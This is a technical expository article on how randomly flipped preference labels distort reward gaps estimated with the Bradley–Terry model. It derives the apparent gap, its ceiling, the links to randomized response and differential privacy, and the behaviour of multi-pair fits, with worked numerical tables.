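# How symmetric label noise distorts Bradley–Terry reward model estimates

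## Pairwise comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model and flipped labels

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, the reward, which is meant to track how good people would judge the response to be. Language model developers train it on a limited set of human judgments, then use it in place of human judges to score the much larger number of responses produced during a language model's training. The judgments are usually comparisons, in which a person reads a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. Some of the resulting labels are flipped, meaning that the dataset records the opposite of what the person judged. This form of label noise is symmetric when every label is equally likely to be flipped. Symmetric noise changes the rewards that the network learns in a way that follows from the formula linking rewards to comparisons.

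*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes one way to collect such data. About 40 contractors supplied the judgements. For each prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine responses, and the researchers split each ranking into all its pairs, so nine responses yielded 36 comparisons. They then trained the reward model on these pairs.

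### From rewards to probabilities

Suppose the prompt asks for a short summary of a news story, and the two responses are A and B. Write Δ for the reward gap, the true reward of A minus the true reward of B. The Bradley–Terry model is the assumption that a judge prefers A with probability

σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)).

The probability is 50 percent at a gap of 0, 73 percent at 1, 88 percent at 2, and 12 percent at −2.

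Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace the model to a 1929 paper by Zermelo and to its formal statement by Bradley and Terry in 1952. In the older notation, every competitor has a positive strength, and the probability that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. The reward is the logarithm of the strength. The Elo rating used in chess is closely related. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) made this comparison in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, where they used the model to train simulated robots and game-playing programs from human choices between short video clips.

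An event with probability p has odds p/(1 − p), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of those odds. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that a judge prefers A are e^Δ, so the log-odds equal the reward gap Δ. Each extra unit of reward gap multiplies the odds by about 2.72.

Nobody observes the true rewards, so developers estimate them by maximum likelihood: they look for the rewards under which the recorded labels would have been most probable. In practice they minimise the log loss, which for a single comparison is

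−log σ(reward of the recorded winner − reward of the recorded loser).

If the comparisons are independent, this loss summed over the dataset is the negative logarithm of the joint probability of all the labels. When the network scores A above B by 3, the loss is about 0.05 if the label favours A and about 3.05 if it favours B. One contrary label can therefore do more to shrink a large gap than dozens of agreeing labels do to widen it.

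For one pair in isolation the best fit has a closed form. Let n judges compare A with B, and let k of the labels favour A. Setting the derivative of the log-likelihood to zero gives σ(fitted gap) = k/n, or

fitted gap = log(k/(n − k)).

With 73 labels out of 100 for A, the fitted gap is 0.99, because the fit matches the frequency of the recorded labels regardless of how they were produced. In practice, reward models are seldom trained on many labels for the same pair. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) points out that each response typically appears in a single comparison, and that the network has to carry information from one pair to another through features the responses share. The one-pair case is still the natural place to start because it doesn't depend on the network.

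### The zero point and the unit of reward

Adding 5 to the rewards of both summaries leaves the gap between them unchanged, and so every probability stays the same. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it uniquely, and under the Bradley–Terry model this is true of reward gaps but not of the zero point. Rewards for language models are even less constrained, because each comparison involves responses to the same prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way of training on comparisons without a separate reward model, contains a lemma that rewards differing only by a function of the prompt lead to identical preferences. Developers set the zero point by convention. The InstructGPT researchers, for example, shifted their rewards so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero.

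Suppose reward had a natural unit, and a judge preferred A with probability σ(g/T), where g is the reward gap in that unit and T is a temperature that divides all gaps. A judge with a very high temperature picks almost at random, and one with a temperature near zero almost always picks the response with the higher reward. Comparisons determine only the ratio g/T, because doubling both g and T leaves every probability unchanged. Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model* makes the same point about the logit model, which extends the Bradley–Terry formula to choices among many options. The logit model's scale parameter, the counterpart of 1/T, only multiplies the other coefficients, so analysts commonly set it to 1. Setting T to 1 also makes the reward gap equal to the log-odds that the judge prefers A.

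The unit of reward therefore depends on how consistently people choose. Suppose two groups of judges have the same opinion of the two summaries, but the second group reads more carefully. The first group chooses A 73 percent of the time and the second 88 percent, so the fitted reward gap is 1 for the first group and 2 for the second. The same problem arises in research on consumer choice, when researchers estimate the weights people give to product attributes. According to *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, some researchers argue that much of the apparent variation in those weights is a pure scale effect, in which some consumers choose more randomly and all their weights shrink together.

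Perfectly consistent judges would leave the unit of reward undefined, because if all n labels favour A, the likelihood keeps rising as the reward gap grows and no finite gap maximises it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves a general version of this for comparisons between sequences of behaviour: choices with Bradley–Terry randomness carry information about the sizes of reward differences, while noiseless choices reveal only the order of the rewards. Judges' inconsistency is therefore useful, but the paper adds that this result relies very heavily on the randomness having exactly the Bradley–Terry form. Flipped labels do not have that form.

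### Close calls and backward labels

Two kinds of randomness can lead to a label that favors the response with the lower reward. One comes from close calls. If A's reward exceeds B's by Δ = 0.4, the model gives a 40 percent chance that a judge prefers B, and a label for B then accurately records the judge's preference. Sun and colleagues show one way this could arise. Each annotator adds a personal bias to each of the two rewards and compares the results, with no randomness in the decision. If the difference between the biases follows a standard logistic distribution across annotators, drawing an annotator at random reproduces the Bradley–Terry probabilities exactly. Sun and colleagues note that the model can also be derived from fixed scores and a random comparison. In both cases σ(Δ) already includes the variation, so a fit to such data recovers the true gap.

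The other sort of error arises between the judgement and the dataset, as when a judge prefers A but clicks on B, or a script swaps two columns. The Bradley–Terry model has no term for these errors, which are called flips. The flip rate ε is the probability that a recorded label is the reverse of the judgement made. A flip reverses the judgement regardless of which response has the higher reward, so if a wavering judge chooses the worse summary but clicks the wrong button, the recorded label favours the better one.

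Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a judge prefers the lower-reward response falls from 12 percent at a reward gap of 2 to 1.8 percent at 4 and 0.25 percent at 6. There is no reason to expect misclicks to become rarer as the gap grows, even when one summary is excellent and the other is gibberish.

Papers use the word "mistake" differently, which can hide the distinction between Bradley–Terry randomness and flipped labels. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* introduces Bradley–Terry randomness as a model of the mistakes that labellers make. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, uses the word only for flips. Its simulated teachers have a "rationality constant", which works as 1/T, and a separate probability of reversing the answer. One teacher follows the Bradley–Terry model with no flips, and another always judges correctly but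 has 10 percent of its answers reversed. Both learning algorithms in the benchmark often performed poorly with either teacher on simulated walking and robot-arm tasks. Each of these teachers has only one defect, but human judges presumably have both. In the InstructGPT project, the contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time. Close calls, slips and lasting differences of taste could all have contributed to their disagreements.

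### The probability of a recorded label

Under symmetric noise the flip rate is the same for every pair and whichever response the judge preferred. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, adopt this model with a rate below one half. Let q be the recorded preference probability, the chance that the label in the dataset favours A. Such a label can come about in two ways. The judge prefers A and the label stays as it is, which has probability (1 − ε)σ(Δ), or the judge prefers B and the label flips, which has probability ε(1 − σ(Δ)). The two cases exclude each other, so their probabilities add:

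q = (1 − ε)σ(Δ) + ε(1 − σ(Δ)) = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ).

The step uses the same ε for both cases. Noise that favours one side needs two rates and gives a different formula. The values below show the effect of two flip rates.

| Reward gap Δ | Judges who prefer A, σ(Δ) | Labels for A, ε = 5% | Labels for A, ε = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 70.8% | 63.9% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 84.3% | 72.8% |
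| 4 | 98.2% | 93.4% | 78.9% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 94.8% | 79.9% |

q stays between ε and 1 − ε, however large the gap. It is above one half whenever Δ is positive, so with enough labels the majority still favors the better response. But q is closer to one half than σ(Δ) is, unless the two responses are equal, so an ordinary fit underestimates the gap. At a flip rate of one half, q is one half for every pair and the labels carry no information.

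### Answering at random

Inattention looks like a different defect. Suppose that a judge ignores the responses in a fraction λ of comparisons and answers by tossing a fair coin. The recorded probability is then

q = λ/2 + (1 − λ)σ(Δ),

which is the flip formula with ε = λ/2. The halving makes sense, since a coin toss agrees half of the time with the answer that the judge would have given anyway. A judge who answers 20 percent of comparisons blindly produces the same distribution of labels as an attentive one whose labels flip 10 percent of the time. The coin does have to be fair. Someone who always chooses the longer response when bored adds noise of another kind.

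In the 2017 paper, Christiano and colleagues modified the Bradley–Terry formula by assuming a 10 percent chance that the human responds uniformly at random. By this equivalence, that amounts to a flip rate of 5 percent, so their predicted probability that a clip is preferred was 0.05 + 0.9σ(Δ). They reasoned that human raters have a constant probability of error, which does not fade as the difference in reward becomes extreme. With this allowance in the fitted formula, a few contrary labels on a lopsided pair do not force the estimated gap down as they would under the plain log loss, which the InstructGPT reward model used.

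The 10 percent figure is best read as a sensible guess. The paper lists the random-response assumption among several modifications that had helped in early experiments, and refers to a later section for an analysis of them. The experiments in that section remove the ensemble of reward predictors, the regularization and the continuing collection of new labels, among other things, but none removes the random-response assumption or tries another percentage.

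### Flips on purpose

In randomized response, the flip rate is known because someone chose it. The method deliberately alters answers at random to protect the people who gave them. Warner's *Randomized Response* proposed it in 1965 for surveys in which people might evade a sensitive question. Utrecht University's *Randomized Response* page explains that the respondent receives two statements and privately uses a game of chance, such as rolling dice, to determine which one to answer with "true" or "untrue". The interviewer cannot tell which statement an answer refers to. If the two statements are opposites and the dice select the second with probability ε, the expected share of "true" answers is ε + (1 − 2ε)π, where π is the share of people for whom the first statement is true. This is the formula for q with π in place of σ(Δ), and the survey's designer, who knows ε, can easily solve it for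 π.

Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, applied the method to reward models. Prompts and responses are often public already, they reason, while the label reveals something personal about the judge. Papers in this field describe the strength of protection by a privacy budget, which many of them also write as ε; here it will be b. The requirement is that changing the true label should change the probability of any reported label by a factor of at most e^b. To meet it, as *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) sets out, one flips each label with probability

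1/(e^b + 1).

A privacy budget of 3 gives a flip rate of 4.7 percent, close to the rate Christiano and colleagues assumed. A budget of 1 protects the judge better but gives a flip rate of 27 percent. Randomized response is still in use. *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (2026) compares it with two other privacy mechanisms on rating labels that can take more than two values.

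When labels are flipped deliberately for privacy, the known flip rate covers only the deliberate flips. *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (2025) considers these flips together with labels corrupted by manipulation or recording errors. If the accidental errors are symmetric and independent of the deliberate flips, a label ends up reversed when exactly one of the two flips happens, so rates ε₁ and ε₂ give a total rate of ε₁ + ε₂ − 2ε₁ε₂. For example, accidental errors at 5 percent and deliberate flips at 10 percent reverse 14 percent of labels, and an analyst who corrects only for the 10 percent will still underestimate the reward gaps.

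## How flips shrink a single reward gap

Suppose that 1,000 judges compare summaries A and B, that the true reward gap Δ is 2, and that each label has a 10 percent chance of flipping. About 881 judges prefer A and 119 prefer B. Flips move about 88 labels from A to B and only 12 from B to A, because A starts with more labels. The dataset then has roughly 805 labels for A and 195 for B. The odds in favour of A drop from 7.4 to 4.1, and a Bradley–Terry fit to this pair gives a gap of about 1.42.

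The apparent gap L is the value that such a fit approaches as the labels for the pair accumulate. With k of n labels for A the fitted gap is log(k/(n − k)), and k/n settles down to the recorded preference probability q, so

L = log(q/(1 − q)).

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) reach the same result from the loss function in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* They show that the expected log loss equals a constant plus a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the fitted model's preference probabilities are from the recorded ones. The divergence is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match, so the best fit reproduces q whenever some choice of rewards can. Such a choice always exists for one pair, because the gap between two rewards can take any value, but it may not exist when there are many pairs.

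### The formula for the apparent gap

Under symmetric noise, q = (1 − ε)σ(Δ) + ε(1 − σ(Δ)). Since σ(Δ) = e^Δ/(1 + e^Δ) and 1 − σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^Δ), the two recorded probabilities have a common denominator:

q = [(1 − ε)e^Δ + ε] / (1 + e^Δ)

1 − q = [(1 − ε) + εe^Δ] / (1 + e^Δ)

The denominator cancels in the ratio, which leaves

L = log[((1 − ε)e^Δ + ε) / ((1 − ε) + εe^Δ)].

L equals Δ when there are no flips and is zero when the flip rate is one half. Swapping the names of A and B reverses the sign of both Δ and L, so we only need to look at positive gaps.

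A second form of the equation is easier to reason with. The margin of preference, s = 2q − 1, is the recorded win rate of A minus that of B. Substituting the expression for q gives s = (1 − 2ε)(2σ(Δ) − 1), so flips multiply the margin by 1 − 2ε, exactly, at every gap. In the example the judges' margin is 0.76 and the recorded margin is 0.61, which is 0.8 times as large. The quantity 2σ(z) − 1 is also tanh(z/2), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. Therefore

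tanh(L/2) = (1 − 2ε) tanh(Δ/2).

The derivation involves only one pair, so ε need only be that pair's flip rate. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses the same expression for q with a rate that varies from pair to pair, depending among other things on the lengths of the responses. The rate is built from features that stay the same when the two responses are swapped, so the formula for L still applies to each pair with its own ε.

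### Small gaps, large gaps and the ceiling

For small gaps, L is close to (1 − 2ε)Δ, because tanh(x) is close to x when x is small. A flip rate of 10 percent therefore removes about a fifth of a small gap. Larger gaps lose a larger share. The table gives L for flip rates of 10 and 30 percent, along with Δ/L, the temperature that would shrink the gap by the same amount.

| True gap Δ | L, ε = 10% | Equivalent temperature | L, ε = 30% | Equivalent temperature |
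|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 1.26 | 0.20 | 2.54 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 1.29 | 0.37 | 2.67 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 1.41 | 0.63 | 3.18 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 1.95 | 0.81 | 4.92 |
| 8 | 2.19 | 3.65 | 0.85 | 9.45 |
| Ceiling | 2.20 | | 0.85 | |

A flip rate of 30 percent is high but plausible. *ROPO* (2024), a paper on training with noisy preferences, cites several studies that found noise levels of 20 to 40 percent, with human annotators and with language models. But it counts both incorrect and ambiguous preferences as noise. Some of the ambiguous ones must be close calls, which the Bradley–Terry model already allows for, so the true flip rates in those datasets are probably lower.

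The slope of L shows why the approximation (1 − 2ε)Δ can only err on the high side. Differentiating the log-odds of q gives

dL/dΔ = (1 − 2ε) · σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)) / [q(1 − q)].

The product p(1 − p) is largest at one half, and q is at least as close to one half as σ(Δ) is, so the fraction is at most 1 and the slope is at most 1 − 2ε. Since L is zero at a gap of zero, it stays below (1 − 2ε)Δ for positive gaps. When 10 percent of labels are flipped, the slope is 0.80 at a gap of 0, 0.53 at a gap of 2 and 0.14 at a gap of 4.

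The same slope appears as a weight in the statistics of mislabelled yes-or-no data. *Robust mislabel logistic regression without modeling mislabel probabilities* (Hung, Jou and Huang, 2016) describes a 1988 model by Copas with a constant mislabelling rate. Fitting this model is equivalent to weighting each observation by an expression that simplifies to dL/dΔ. An observation with large log-odds gets little weight, since even a substantial change in its true log-odds would hardly alter how often each label appears. Hung and colleagues consider it a drawback that the weight depends only on the log-odds, because correctly labelled observations with large log-odds lose influence too.

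As Δ grows, the judges approach unanimity, q approaches 1 − ε, and L levels off at

log((1 − ε)/ε).

This ceiling is 2.20 at a flip rate of 10 percent, 2.94 at 5 percent and 4.60 at 1 percent. Halving a low flip rate raises the ceiling by only about 0.7, so even rare flips can greatly shrink large gaps. At a gap of 8, about 3 judges in 10,000 prefer B. With 1 percent flips, B gets about 103 labels in 10,000, nearly all of them errors. The apparent gap is then 4.56, a little over half of the true one, while the same flip rate shrinks a small gap by only 2 percent. Christiano and colleagues included random answers in their formula for essentially this reason.

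When labels are flipped deliberately for privacy, a privacy budget of b calls for a flip rate of 1/(e^b + 1). Substituting that rate into the expression above gives a ceiling of exactly b on the apparent gap. With a budget of 1, for example, no pair can have an apparent gap above 1, however large its true gap. This ceiling is another form of the privacy guarantee, which limits how strongly a reported label can indicate the judge's true answer.

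Call the ceiling C. Because tanh(C/2) = 1 − 2ε, the tanh equation becomes

tanh(L/2) = tanh(C/2) tanh(Δ/2),

in which the ceiling and the true gap are interchangeable. Engineers use this equation to decode messages sent over noisy channels. LNTwww's *Exercise 4.5*, from an online course in communications engineering, combines log-odds of 1.0 and 5.0 for two received symbols and gets 0.984. For reward models, 0.984 is the apparent gap when the true gap is 1 and the flip rate is 0.7 percent, which puts the ceiling at 5. It is also the apparent gap when the true gap is 5 and the flip rate is 27 percent, which puts the ceiling at 1. The two problems share their mathematics because a label for A can arise in two ways: the judge prefers A and the label survives, or neither of these things happens.

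*Logical Activation Functions* (2021), a paper on neural network design, approximates the log-odds that two independent events both happen or both fail by the smaller of their two log-odds. By this approximation, the apparent gap is roughly the true gap or the ceiling, whichever is smaller. The estimate is always slightly too high, and the error is largest when the true gap is near the ceiling, but it stays below log 2, or about 0.69. With 10 percent flips, for instance, a true gap of 2.20, which is also the ceiling, shrinks to 1.52.

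### Where the likeness to a temperature change ends

For pairs with small reward gaps, symmetric flips at rate ε have almost exactly the same effect as a temperature of 1/(1 − 2ε), which is 1.25 for a flip rate of 10 percent and 2.5 for 30 percent. If every pair in a dataset had a gap below 1, a temperature of about 1.27 would describe the effect of 10 percent flips to within 2 percent.

For large gaps, flips no longer act like a fixed temperature. A temperature of 1.25 would turn true gaps of 4 and 8 into 3.2 and 6.4, so the second would still be twice the first. Flips at 10 percent turn them into 2.05 and 2.19. The second is still larger, because L always increases with Δ, but almost all of the difference is gone. No single temperature produces both results, because it would have to be 1.95 for the gap of 4 and 3.65 for the gap of 8.

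*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) has a handy example of a pure temperature change. If simulated judges label a pair correctly 90 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, they label it correctly only 75 percent of the time at a temperature of 2. A flip rate of 18.75 percent would do the same to that pair. Here is what the two changes do to an easier pair and a harder one:

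| True gap Δ | Labels for A, no noise | Temperature doubled | Flip rate 18.75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 56.2% | 57.7% |
| 2.2 | 90.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 95.3% | 81.1% |

Doubling the temperature distorts the pair with the small reward gap more than flips do, but flips distort the pair with the large gap far more. At a gap of 6, the worse response wins about 5 percent of the labels after the temperature change and 19 percent after the flips.

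This distinction matters when interpreting experiments on noisy judges. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* tests its method of correcting a faulty reward function under noise in a small simulated grid world. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.1 did not affect performance, but doubling it reduced performance. When two options have nearly equal rewards, a temperature of 1.1 is equivalent to a flip rate of about 4.5 percent. But flips at that rate would also cap every apparent gap at about 3, while changing the temperature imposes no cap, so it's hard to tell from this test whether the method would tolerate flips at that rate.

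Because flips compress large gaps, the apparent gaps between different pairs can be inconsistent. Suppose summary A is better than B by 4, and B is better than C by 4. With 10 percent of labels flipped, these two apparent gaps add up to 4.09, but comparing A with C directly gives 2.19. No single set of rewards can match all three pairs, though this problem arises only when fitting many pairs together.

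### A looser bound from the privacy literature

In *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, Chowdhury and colleagues prove an upper bound on the log-odds of a randomised label. They write ε for the privacy budget, and their multiplier σ(ε) is the probability that a label survives unflipped. With ε as the flip rate, the bound for positive gaps is

L ≤ (1 − ε)Δ.

The proof treats the two parts of L = log q − log(1 − q) separately. First, q is a weighted average of σ(Δ) and the smaller number 1 − σ(Δ), so log q is at most log σ(Δ). Second, the logarithm of a weighted average is at least the weighted average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so

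log(1 − q) ≥ (1 − ε) log(1 − σ(Δ)) + ε log σ(Δ).

Subtracting the second from the first leaves (1 − ε) times log[σ(Δ)/(1 − σ(Δ))], which is (1 − ε)Δ.

The bound (1 − ε)Δ is correct but looser than the bound (1 − 2ε)Δ, which follows from the slope. For small gaps, nearly all of the difference comes from the first step, which replaces an average with its larger member and loosens the bound by about εΔ. Jensen's inequality adds almost nothing. At a flip rate of 10 percent and a true gap of 1, the looser bound is 0.90, the tighter one is 0.80 and the actual value is 0.78. The bounds differ most as the flip rate approaches one half, where L and (1 − 2ε)Δ go to zero but (1 − ε)Δ approaches half the true gap. Neither bound helps much for very large gaps. At a true gap of 8 and a flip rate of 10 percent, they are 7.2 and 6.4, both far above the ceiling of 2.20.

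Chowdhury and colleagues didn't need a sharp constant. They used the bound to show that randomised labels have smaller log-odds than the originals, then designed a loss function whose predicted scores have the original log-odds. Their argument in *Provably Robust DPO* needs even less, because they cite the earlier result only for the fact that the two log-odds differ. The constant does matter for working out how much of a reward gap is left. At a flip rate of 30 percent, a constant of 1 − ε would allow up to 70 percent of a small gap to survive, but the real figure is 40 percent.

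### Unanimous judges and finite gaps

Without flips, a pair on which all judges agree has no finite best fit. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that having too few labels can produce the same result even when judges disagree. In their example, 80 percent of judges prefer one response, which corresponds to a true gap of 1.39. With only five labels, all five favour that response about a third of the time, and the fitted gap is then infinite.

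When labels are plentiful, flips keep the fitted gap finite even if all judges prefer A. If 10 percent of the labels flip, A gets 90 percent of the labels and the fitted gap settles at 2.20. That value depends on the flip rate, not on how much better A is. The simulated teacher from Lee and colleagues that errs only through 10 percent flips is an example. Given enough labels, a separate fit to each pair would return a gap of 2.20, whether the true rewards differed slightly or greatly.

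This protection works only if at least one label is flipped. With unanimous judges and a 10 percent flip rate, 20 labels all favour A about 12 percent of the time, and 100 labels do so about once in 38,000 datasets. Reward models are typically trained on one label per pair, which is always unanimous, so something else has to keep their rewards finite. In practice, much of the restraint comes from regularisation, meaning penalties and other limits on how closely the network fits its data. Christiano and colleagues adjusted their penalty to keep the loss on held-out comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that the resulting underfitting is a benefit, for reasons related to the policy trained on the rewards.

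A developer who knows the flip rate ε can undo the shrinkage by fitting q = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ) in place of σ(Δ). The fitted gap can then be infinite again, even when the labels are not unanimous. With ε set to 10 percent, A's predicted share of the labels stays below 90 percent for any finite gap. If 93 labels out of 100 favour A, a larger gap always fits better, so there is no finite optimum. When the judges really are unanimous for A, chance alone pushes A's share of the labels above 90 percent about half of the time.

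The threshold depends on the flip rate used in the formula. If the estimate of that rate is too high, the largest share of labels that the formula can predict is too low, and more of the lopsided pairs end up without a finite gap. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) tries a version of the formula from Christiano and colleagues that uses cross-validation to learn the chance of random answering, and thus the implied flip rate, from the data.

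## What a reward model fitted to many flipped comparisons converges to

Flipping some labels produces apparent reward gaps that don't add up, as the gaps in a reward model must. Suppose A is truly better than B by 2, and B is better than C by 2. At a flip rate of 10 percent, each of these gaps appears as 1.42, which would put A 2.83 above C, but direct comparisons of A with C give an apparent gap of only 2.05.

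The same failure shows up in the odds. Without flips, the odds are 7.4 to 1 for each step and 54.6 to 1 for A over C, which is the product of the two. With flips, the odds are 4.1 to 1 for each step, but the recorded odds for A over C are 7.7 to 1 instead of the product, 17 to 1. Pukdee and colleagues prove that comparisons fit a Bradley–Terry model if and only if one can give each response a positive number such that the odds for every compared pair equal the ratio of its two numbers. The odds for A over C must then equal the product of the odds for the two steps.

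Three responses with different rewards always fail the test if judges compare all three pairs and some labels flip, at any rate below one half. The slope of L falls as the gap grows, so the apparent gap between the best and worst responses is always smaller than the sum of the two apparent gaps between neighbors. If judges never compare A with C, the model can fit the other two pairs perfectly with gaps of 1.42 and 1.42. More compared pairs constrain the fit more. Fang and colleagues count n − 1 free gaps for n responses, against n(n − 1)/2 pair probabilities. InstructGPT's contractors ranked nine responses for some prompts, which gives 8 free gaps to match 36 probabilities.

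Pukdee and colleagues also describe a way to build a dataset that automatically fits the model. For each prompt, the developer draws the winner from one source of responses and the loser independently from another, such as a good text generator and a bad one. The fitted reward of a response is then the logarithm of how many times likelier the first source is to produce it than the second. Swapping winner and loser in a share ε of the pairs breaks this fit too, because the recorded winner and loser are no longer independent. If the recorded winner looks like the bad generator's work, its opponent probably came from the good one.

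Under symmetric noise, the recorded preference probability still depends only on the reward gap and still rises with it. Flipped data therefore follow a model from a wider family, surveyed by Fang and colleagues, that allows other increasing curves in place of σ. An ordinary fit shares this general structure but uses σ, which is the wrong curve for flipped data.

### The closest Bradley–Terry model

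When no set of rewards matches all the recorded probabilities, training has to compromise. Let w be the share of all comparisons that involve a given pair, whichever response won. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the Kullback–Leibler divergences of the separate pairs then add up, so the expected log loss equals a constant plus the sum, over all pairs, of

w × KL(q ‖ σ(fitted gap)),

where KL is the pair's divergence. (Their version has an extra constant factor, which makes no difference to the best fit.) The proof groups together the labels for A over B and those for B over A. Together they contribute w times the cross-entropy

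−q log σ(fitted gap) − (1 − q) log(1 − σ(fitted gap)).

Cross-entropy is the entropy of the label plus the KL divergence between the recorded and fitted probabilities. The entropy does not depend on the fitted rewards, so minimising the loss finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the recorded probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often judges compared it.

The amount of shrinkage then depends on which pairs the developer collected. The table shows the large-sample fits for A, B and C when 10 percent of labels flip.

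| Pairs compared, equally often | Fitted A − B | Fitted B − C | Fitted A − C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C | 1.42 | 1.42 | 2.83 |
| All three | 1.21 | 1.21 | 2.43 |
| A–B and A–C | 1.42 | 0.63 | 2.05 |
| True gaps | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The judges and the flip rate are the same in every row, but the fitted gap between B and C varies from 0.63 to 1.42. Dividing the true gap of 2 by these values gives equivalent temperatures of 3.2 and 1.4. In the third row, judges never compare B with C, so the fitted gap between them is 2.05 − 1.42 = 0.63. Flips shrink large gaps by a larger proportion than small ones, so a dataset of close pairs yields a wider reward scale than one that compares the best responses with the worst.

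A pair's influence depends on q as well as on the number of comparisons. If the fitted gap differs from the apparent gap by a small amount m, the divergence is about q(1 − q)m²/2. Since q(1 − q) is 0.157 for A against B and 0.101 for A against C, a comparison of A with C affects the fitted gaps roughly two-thirds as much as a comparison of A with B.

*Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) proves that Elo ratings have a unique long-run solution even when the system's assumptions fail, but that without additivity this solution depends on how often each pair of players meets. The paper mainly studies games like rock-paper-scissors, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Flipped comparisons contain no such cycles, but they are not additive either, so the ratings still depend on how often each pair is compared.

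Fitting a reward model to comparisons is a form of logistic regression, the standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes. Chatterjee, Bandyopadhyay and Adhya (2016) warn in *Pseudo-likelihood and bootstrapped pseudo-likelihood inference in logistic regression model with misclassified responses* that ignoring wrong labels in logistic regression may severely bias estimates towards zero. All the fitted gaps in the table are indeed too small, but a fitted gap between two responses that judges never compare can also be too large or have the wrong sign.

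### When a single temperature is exact

Flips can shrink all the fitted gaps by the same factor, even when some of the true gaps are large. Suppose the true reward and the reward model are both weighted sums of the same features of the response. Let d be the list of feature differences between the two responses in a pair, and let v be the true weights, so the true gap is the weighted sum v·d. Under certain conditions, the fitted weights converge to c·v for a single positive number c, and flips then have exactly the same effect as a temperature of 1/c.

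The result comes from work on regressions that use the wrong curve. Ruud (1983), in *Sufficient Conditions for the Consistency of Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, gave conditions under which the estimated weights in models of choice are right up to a common scaling factor. Li and Duan (1989), in *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation*, proved a more general version. Their version requires the outcome to depend on the features only through one weighted sum, which holds here because the flip rate is the same for every pair. The loss must be convex in the fitted gap, as the log loss is, and the expected loss must have a proper minimum. Finally, the data must be such that, for any other weights b, the average of b·d among pairs with the same true gap is a linear function of that gap.

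Elliptical distributions, such as the multivariate normal, meet the last condition. Their contours of equal density are ellipses, or ellipsoids in higher dimensions, with the same centre and shape. The differences between compared responses should be centred at zero, which a developer can arrange by randomising which response comes first. If responses vary more for some prompts than for others but the distribution has the same shape for every prompt, the pooled differences are still elliptical.

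Park and Weisberg (1995), in *Fisher Consistency of GEE Models Under Link Misspecification*, give a short proof. Take any candidate weights b and consider all pairs that share some true gap v·d. The candidate's fitted gaps b·d vary among these pairs, but the labels have nothing to do with that variation. Since the loss is convex, replacing each fitted gap with the average for its group cannot raise the expected loss (Jensen's inequality). By the linearity condition, that average is a constant c times the true gap. So

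expected loss at b·d ≥ expected loss at c(v·d).

For any candidate, then, some multiple of the true weights does at least as well, and the best fit must be such a multiple.

Li and Duan's theorem does not give the size of c. *Variable Screenings in Binary Response Regressions with Multivariate Normal Predictors* (2014) derives explicit multiples for a class of curves when the features are normally distributed. For flipped comparisons with normal feature differences, setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives

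c · E[σ′(cΔ)] = (1 − 2ε) · E[σ′(Δ)],

where σ′(z) = σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) is the slope of the logistic curve and E is the average over pairs. The fitted curve therefore has the same average slope as the recorded probabilities. With 10 percent of labels flipped, the equation has these solutions:

| Standard deviation of true gaps | Multiple c | Temperature 1/c |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 1.35 |
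| 2 | 0.64 | 1.56 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 2.19 |

The temperature is the same for every pair in a dataset but differs between datasets with the same flip rate, because it depends on how widely the true gaps vary. It also doesn't make the fit accurate for each pair. When the true gaps have a standard deviation of 2, the model fits a true gap of 0.5 as 0.32, though the apparent gap is 0.40. It fits a true gap of 6 as 3.83, well above the ceiling of 2.20 on apparent gaps. For that pair, the model predicts that 98 percent of labels will favor the better response, but flips reduce the actual share to just under 90 percent.

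Simulations by Cramer (2005), in *Omitted Variables and Misspecified Disturbances in the Logit Model*, also suggest that average slopes are more stable than coefficients. He drew the explanatory variables from normal distributions and replaced the logistic random term with terms from other distributions. In the most extreme case, where the random term took only two values, the estimated coefficient fell from about 1.0 to 0.84, but the average effect on the probability fell only from 0.128 to 0.121. This stability is less useful with flipped labels, because the fit reproduces the average slope for the recorded labels, which the flips have already multiplied by 1 − 2ε.

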